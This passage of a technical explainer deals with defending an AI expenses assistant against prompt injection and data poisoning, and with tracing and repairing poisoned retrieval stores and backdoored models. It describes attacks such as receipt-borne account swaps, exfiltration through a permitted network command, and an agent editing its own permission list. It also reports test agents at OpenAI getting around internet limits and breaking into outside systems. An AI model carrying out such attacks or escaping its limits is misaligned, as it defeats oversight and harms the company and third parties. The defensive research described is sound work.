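The plan contains one payment, so the hidden line cannot add another. It might still get the quarantined model to report €2,180 instead of €180, but the third step would then block the payment because it exceeds the €200 limit. The false account passes through all three steps unchanged. The fixed plan prevents calls outside it, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also counts an injection as successful if it corrupts a value that the plan uses, which the fixed plan does not prevent.

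Trust labels can stop the second, depending on the rule. The account came from a receipt, so it is labelled untrusted. If the payment tool accepts only trusted accounts, the software blocks this payment, but it also blocks payment of every genuine hotel receipt. If the company relaxes the rule so that the assistant can pay genuine receipts, the €180 payment to the attacker also goes through.

The labels cannot show whether the account number is genuine, because they record where it came from, and a genuine number comes from the same place. *PlanGuard* (2026) has the same problem with the request "Pay the bill in the email". Its planner can confirm that the user wanted a payment but not who should receive it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) states the problem formally. If an agent sees the same thing in an honest case and a fraudulent one, it must act with the same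 probability *p* in both, so it makes a share *p* of the honest payments and the same share of the fraudulent ones. Without further evidence, the agent cannot reduce fraudulent payments without also completing fewer honest ones.

The company has that evidence in its supplier register. The plan should take only the hotel's name from the receipt, look it up in the register, and pay the account listed there, so that the €180 goes to the hotel. If the hotel is not in the register, the software holds the payment. The software should also compare the amount with the booking, because a false €199 would be within the limit.

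Strictly, even the account from the register is tainted, because the software used an untrusted name to choose the entry. The company has to make an explicit exception for it, which is reasonable because an attacker who controls the name can at most send the money to another registered supplier. The exception makes the register worth attacking, so people who can edit it should not also be able to approve payments.

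### Permissions and typed arguments

A company can also limit what the assistant can do. The payment tool could accept only registered payees and cap payments per claim and per day. The employee lookup could return only the claimant's record, and the assistant could have no general email or web access. These limits don't require labels and apply however the model behaves.

An attacker can get around limits on tools and arguments by misusing a permission the assistant needs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An injected instruction can make it send out confidential data in a plausible message. In Choi and colleagues' tests, these limits let through 22.2% of attacks, but the agent still completed 81.4% of harmless tasks, so they are a good first step for a company that finds strict labels too burdensome.

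The limits also have to cover every way an agent could get around them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it allowed a common network test without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could use that test to send out passwords. Another coding agent, Amp, could edit the file that listed its own permitted commands. For the same reason, the expenses assistant should have no write access to its payment limits.

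The paper also discusses a case with no outside attacker. During internal tests at OpenAI with some safeguards switched off, agents got around limits on internet access through a shared service for downloading software, then broke into systems at Hugging Face. Critics take this as evidence that outside controls cannot contain capable models. The paper replies that the controls left a gap, because the download service would forward requests that the agents could not make directly. That is fair, but finding every such gap is difficult, and more capable agents will be better at finding them.

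Typed arguments restrict the form of a value. An amount must be a number and a currency must come from a list, which leaves little room to insert an instruction for whatever reads the value next. But typing doesn't ensure that the value is correct. The attacker's account number has the right length and valid check digits, just like the hotel's.

### Human approval

The company could have a person approve every payment, but Costa et al. and Beurer-Kellner et al. both warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without looking.

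A careful approver can also make the wrong decision if the explanation on the screen comes from the model the attacker misled. Choi and colleagues tried false-data attacks on three coding agents that ask before running a command. Each agent justified the command with the forged information, and the researchers judged that a user would probably approve it. Automatic warnings helped little. A tool that checks whether an agent's actions match the user's request referred 14 of the 108 AgentDojo attacks to a person, but it gave the right reason for only one.

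The approval screen should therefore show facts that software has taken from trusted records, such as "this account is not in the supplier register", and leave out the model's reasoning. The company should also ask staff for approval less often. If it pays 1,000 claims a week and limits approval requests to the 50 that involve a new or changed account, staff have time to check those 50 by telephone, using a number that did not come from the receipt.

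Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can make changes or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example through human approval or another reliable check.

Copilot had all three when the EchoLeak attack succeeded, and so does the expenses assistant. The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, before anyone has written a policy or labelled any data. But an agent that passes can still do harm. For example, an assistant that only reads policy documents and answers employees' questions cannot change anything, but if someone edits the policy to allow it, the assistant will tell employees they may spend €400 on dinner.

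### When the next step depends on the text

The main objection to strict separation is that many useful tasks cannot be fully planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to complete everything due today on a to-do list, the agent has to read the list to know what to do. *APEX* (2026) argues that designs that hide untrusted data from the planner cannot express such tasks. It adds that users often authorise an agent to act on what it reads, as when someone asks the agent to pay Alice and it has to look up her account number.

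How much this matters depends on the type of task. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that the right sequence of steps depended on the data in 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks, but only 10% of travel tasks and 5% of office tasks.

Some of these tasks need less freedom than they seem to. To add any meeting mentioned in recent emails to the calendar, an agent needs one yes-or-no answer before it can continue, and FIDES can obtain that answer safely. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes checks and alternative branches into the plan in advance, and the agents completed more tasks when the planner had better prompts. Dependence on data was still the main limit in the paper's experiments.

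*ActGuard* (2026) replaces the complete plan with a prediction at each step. Before the agent sees the result of its current action, it predicts which tools it might reasonably use next. If it then requests a tool it did not predict, the software examines the request more closely. This lets the agent change course, but the protection is weaker because an instruction the agent read two steps earlier could influence the prediction, and the method does not predict the tools' arguments.

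*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that much of this remains unsolved. Nobody has a reliable way to turn a plain-language request into an exact policy, and having a model write the policy brings back the uncertainty the policy was meant to remove.

The expenses assistant is an easier case than a general-purpose agent, because most claims need the same few steps. The company can write those steps as a plan once, have people review it, and use the model only to read receipts and find policy passages. For claims that don't fit the plan, such as one where a hotel emails to offer a choice between a refund and a credit note, a second agent with no access to the payment tool could read the correspondence and draft a reply for a member of staff to send.

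## Tracing poisoned data and repairing the system

Suppose an auditor finds that the expenses assistant approved a €400 dinner when the limit is €40. The assistant may have got the wrong limit from a policy passage, a summary, a saved memory or the model's weights, and each needs a different repair. Asking it again may not reveal the cause, because models can answer the same question differently and the documents may have changed since. The company needs a record of the model's inputs and actions at the time.

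### What to log

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists details to log for each interaction, including the time, user, full prompt and reply, model version, documents retrieved, tools called, and an identifier that links entries from different systems. The list omits document versions, so a log that followed it exactly might not show whether the assistant read version 13 or 14 of the travel policy. The table below adds the missing provenance.

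| Log entry | Provenance to keep with it | What it helps investigators find |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Digests of the weights and standing instructions; a link to the training attestation | The datasets that could have affected the decision |
| Retrieved passages | Document version, digest and the account that admitted it | Where a false statement entered the store |
| Summaries, graph entries and memories | Identifiers of every source | Poison that arrived through derived text |
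| Tool calls | Arguments, results and the source of each argument | Payments that used an untrusted value |

These logs contain personal data and take up a lot of space. The Coalition for Secure AI advises companies to set data retention periods when they design the system. A company could delete the full text of prompts after a few months but keep the identifiers and digests for years, since an attacker may wait that long to use a backdoor.

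Under the framework, investigators should also copy the evidence, including the index and the model's weights, before they contain the attack. The company should make an exception for the expenses assistant's payment tool and disable it immediately, because this destroys no evidence and any delay could cost money. It should copy the assistant's memory before clearing it, so that the evidence there isn't lost.

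Investigators can then replay the logged request several times on an isolated copy of the system. If the assistant refuses the claim when they remove one passage, that passage probably caused the approval. If it still approves the claim when every passage comes from a known good version, they can give the same input to an older model. If the older model refuses the claim, the problem is probably in the newer model's weights.

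### Finding the passages behind an answer

If the log names the passage and its version, comparing that version with the previous one may be enough to identify the poisoned text. But other poisoned passages may rank just below those the assistant retrieved, and the assistant would retrieve them instead once someone deletes the first ones. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a tool that also searches for these lower-ranked passages.

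RAGForensics starts with a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It retrieves the five closest passages and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside the passages the model flags, retrieves five more from what remains, and continues until it has found five that look clean. It needs to read the store and query the retrieval software and a language model, but it doesn't need the weights of either.

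In tests with three attacks on three sets of questions, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. To distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake, the researchers remove the flagged passages and ask the question again. If the answer is still wrong, they conclude that no attack caused it. A company with a fine-tuned model can't conclude that, because a backdoor in the weights could still cause the wrong answer after the passages are removed.

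Much the same team later found a serious weakness in RAGForensics. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested it against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On two sets of questions, it missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned passages. The researchers attribute the misses to instructions in the poisoned text that misled the model judging it. This is a form of prompt injection, a danger that the Coalition for Secure AI also warns about.

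Their replacement, RAGOrigin, relies on measurements instead of a model's opinion of each passage. It ranks the store by similarity to the question and gives the model five passages at a time, stopping when half the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. If the first two groups produce it and the next two don't, RAGOrigin examines those 20 passages. It gives each passage *u* a score:

responsibility(u) = (E(u) + Q(u) + A(u)) / 3

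*E* is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question. *Q* measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage. *A* measures how well the model can predict the wrong answer after reading both the passage and the question. RAGOrigin puts the three measurements on a common scale and averages them. It then divides the passages into two clusters by score and flags the cluster with the higher scores.

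Across nine attacks and five sets of questions, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean passages it examined and missed no more than about 1% of the poisoned ones. Each search took about two seconds on a machine with eight high-end graphics chips and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. Like RAGForensics, it needs access to the store but not to the weights of the retrieval software or the main model. It also needs the small model's probabilities, so the company would run an open model itself.

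RAGOrigin also withstood three attacks that the researchers designed to evade it, though other attackers might find more effective ones. A more practical problem is that dividing passages into two clusters nearly always flags something, even if nobody caused the wrong answer deliberately. Someone should therefore read the flagged passages and check their provenance before deleting them or accusing their author.

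### Finding the training data behind a decision

A fine-tuned model has no list of retrieved passages to check, but the company can train models with and without each contributor's examples and test them on the known wrong decision. It might use the same method when screening data, but without a known wrong decision to test. If two contractors planted the same backdoor, removing only one contractor's tickets leaves the other's in the training data, so neither appears responsible. To detect this, the company would also have to leave out contributors in groups.

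Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, avoid repeated training by comparing gradients. The gradient for an example shows how the weights would have to change to make the model more likely to give that example's answer. If the gradient for a ticket points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the wrong decision, training on the ticket probably made that decision more likely. For a training example *z* and a wrong decision *e*, UTrace computes

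influence(z, e) = Σₜ ηₜ × cos(gₜ(z), gₜ(e))

Here gₜ is the gradient at saved checkpoint *t*, and ηₜ is the training step size there. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

UTrace then scores each contributor by averaging only their most influential examples, because averaging all of them could hide a small amount of poison. Suppose a contractor rewrote 900 replies, and 40 are poisoned with an influence of 0.8 each, while the rest have none. The average over all 900 is less than 0.04, but the average of the top 32 is 0.8. Using the top 32 worked well in the researchers' image tests, but other models may need a different number.

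To use this method, the company has to plan before training to save checkpoints and, at each checkpoint, a compressed gradient for every example. It also needs full access to the model's weights, which rules out most hosted models. With the saved gradients, it can trace a mistake later even if it no longer has the original data.

Rose and colleagues built UTrace for organisations that pool training data without showing it to one another. With the cryptography this requires, preparing the gradient records for one image classifier took at least 374 hours. Tracing a mistake then took between 44 seconds and about four minutes on a local network. A company examining its own data could leave out the cryptography, which should greatly reduce the computation needed.

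The tests used ten contributors, up to four of them malicious, and an accusation threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate. Against a simple image backdoor, UTrace identified at least 95% of the malicious contributors. It did much worse when the poisoned images had correct labels and only slight changes. In one such attack, Witches' Brew, it identified the malicious contributor in half of the tests that had only one, and it identified none when there were four. The contributor it ranked highest was still malicious in every test of this attack, so the ranking is more useful for choosing whom to investigate first than for deciding whom to accuse.

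All of these tests used classifiers, including one that judged whether film reviews were positive, rather than models that write text. UTrace is promising, but its error rate on an assistant with billions of weights is unknown. The expenses company has only about 15 people writing replies, so it could more safely rely on retraining the model without the replies of some writers.

### Deleting a passage and everything made from it

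Deleting version 14 of the travel policy will not necessarily remove the €400 limit from the assistant's answers. The limit may also be in a summary, a graph entry like those in LightRAG, a stored answer that the software reuses for common questions, or a note in the assistant's memory. If each derived item has a list of its sources, software can find them all by repeating one step:

1. Start a list with version 14 and all its passages.
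2. Add every item that has a source on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The company then deletes everything on the list and recreates what it still needs from version 13. If stored answers have no source lists, the company can clear every answer created since version 14 entered the store. This loses little, because the assistant can answer those questions again. Clearing all of the assistant's memories from the same period would lose useful notes, so source lists matter more for memories.

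Some search indexes only mark a deleted passage as hidden. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, Ghost Vectors, which found that hidden embeddings stayed in the index and that an attacker could turn them back into text until the index was rebuilt. The study concerned confidentiality and did not show hidden passages returning in searches. Rebuilding the index is still the safer choice after poisoning, and the Coalition for Secure AI includes it in its sample procedure for poisoned retrieval data. The company should also check its backups, since restoring one from May could bring back version 14.

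### Rolling back, retraining or unlearning

Rolling back to an older model is the quickest repair for poisoned weights. The company can use training attestations to choose the newest model whose datasets contain none of the suspect records. The older model lacks whatever later training added, so it may handle recent types of claim badly.

Retraining without the suspect records takes longer but keeps the rest of the data. The company should start from the original base model, because backdoors in the poisoned one can survive further training on clean data. If investigators have found the trigger, they can test for it directly. A repaired model should refuse claims without receipts equally reliably whether or not they contain the phrase "Larkfield offsite". The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before restoring service, then restoring it in stages with extra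 monitoring.

Unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. It appeals most to developers of large base models, for whom retraining may be too expensive. But a model can stop showing a behaviour while keeping what caused it. Liu and colleagues therefore classify an unlearning method as suppression rather than removal if its developers measured only how often the system refused forbidden questions.

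Rose and colleagues found that, in classifiers, fast, approximate unlearning can differ greatly from retraining without the data, and that attackers can exploit the difference. They compared their own method, UTrace, with one that approximately unlearns each contributor's data in turn and checks whether the model's mistake disappears. When they added false labels to the poison of two malicious contributors, the unlearning method identified only 6% of the malicious contributors, compared with 99% for UTrace. Unlearning clean data could also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. The comparison favours UTrace, however, because the researchers designed these attacks to defeat unlearning and left attacks tailored to UTrace for future work.

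Huang and colleagues got more encouraging results when they removed backdoors from language models, though traces of the trigger remained in one model. A company that fine-tunes on a few thousand tickets can usually afford to retrain, so it has little reason to risk an incomplete removal. It could use unlearning as a stopgap while the new model trains, with the payment tool still disabled.

### Revoking a signer

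If an attacker has used someone's signing key or account, the company must stop accepting that person's signatures and find what it has already accepted. The Coalition for Secure AI says to revoke leaked keys but gives no procedure for the second task. The records described earlier make one possible:

1. Remove the signer from the admission gate's list of accepted identities. With Sigstore, this means blocking the account.
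2. Set the earliest time at which the attacker could have had access. Use times from the gate or a transparency log, not from the signatures themselves.
3. Search the gate's decisions for everything admitted after that time because of this signer, including changes that the signer approved as a second reviewer.
4. Follow those items into later datasets, models, indexes and summaries, and quarantine what depends on them.
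5. Have someone else review the quarantined items and sign the clean ones.

Step 4 is much easier if each signed item refers to the signed items it came from. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes this as signature chaining, the middle stage of the coalition's plan for adopting model signing.

Revoking a key without setting a start time can cause an outage. If the software checks signatures whenever it loads a model, it will reject every model signed with that key, including those signed years before the key was stolen. The company should keep a known good model with a second valid signature from a different key, so it has one to run during the investigation.

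### A compromised supplier account

Suppose the company bought 2,000 tickets from a supplier and added them to its own 6,212 to make version 2.4.0 of the dataset. It trained the current model on that version. It also had another model use the supplier's tickets to write 12 help articles for the retrieval store. The supplier now reports that an intruder used one employee's account for most of November. That account wrote 140 of the supplier's tickets and edited another 60.

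The company disables the payment tool, copies the evidence, stops accepting deliveries from the supplier and returns to the model trained on version 2.3.0. Its next steps depend on how detailed its provenance records are.

| | Provenance for each ticket | Provenance for the supplier's dataset only |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect tickets | 200 | 2,000 |
| Time to read them, at two minutes each | About 7 hours | About 67 hours |
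| Tickets left for immediate retraining | 8,012 | 6,212 |
| Help articles to withdraw | The 2 that used suspect tickets | All 12 |

With only one provenance statement for the merged dataset, all 8,212 tickets would be suspect.

The narrower search relies on the supplier's account of the attack, which could be wrong if the intruder used a second login or altered the records of who wrote which ticket. Records that the supplier signed and delivered before the break-in are safe from later changes, but these tickets date from the break-in. The company could therefore retrain on its own 6,212 tickets first and add the other 1,800 back after checking a sample. If 40 of those 1,800 were also poisoned, a random sample of 200 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one.

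Repairing the model does not recover money already paid out. The company can use the log to find the claims the poisoned model decided, run them through the repaired model, and have staff review every paid claim that the repaired model refuses.
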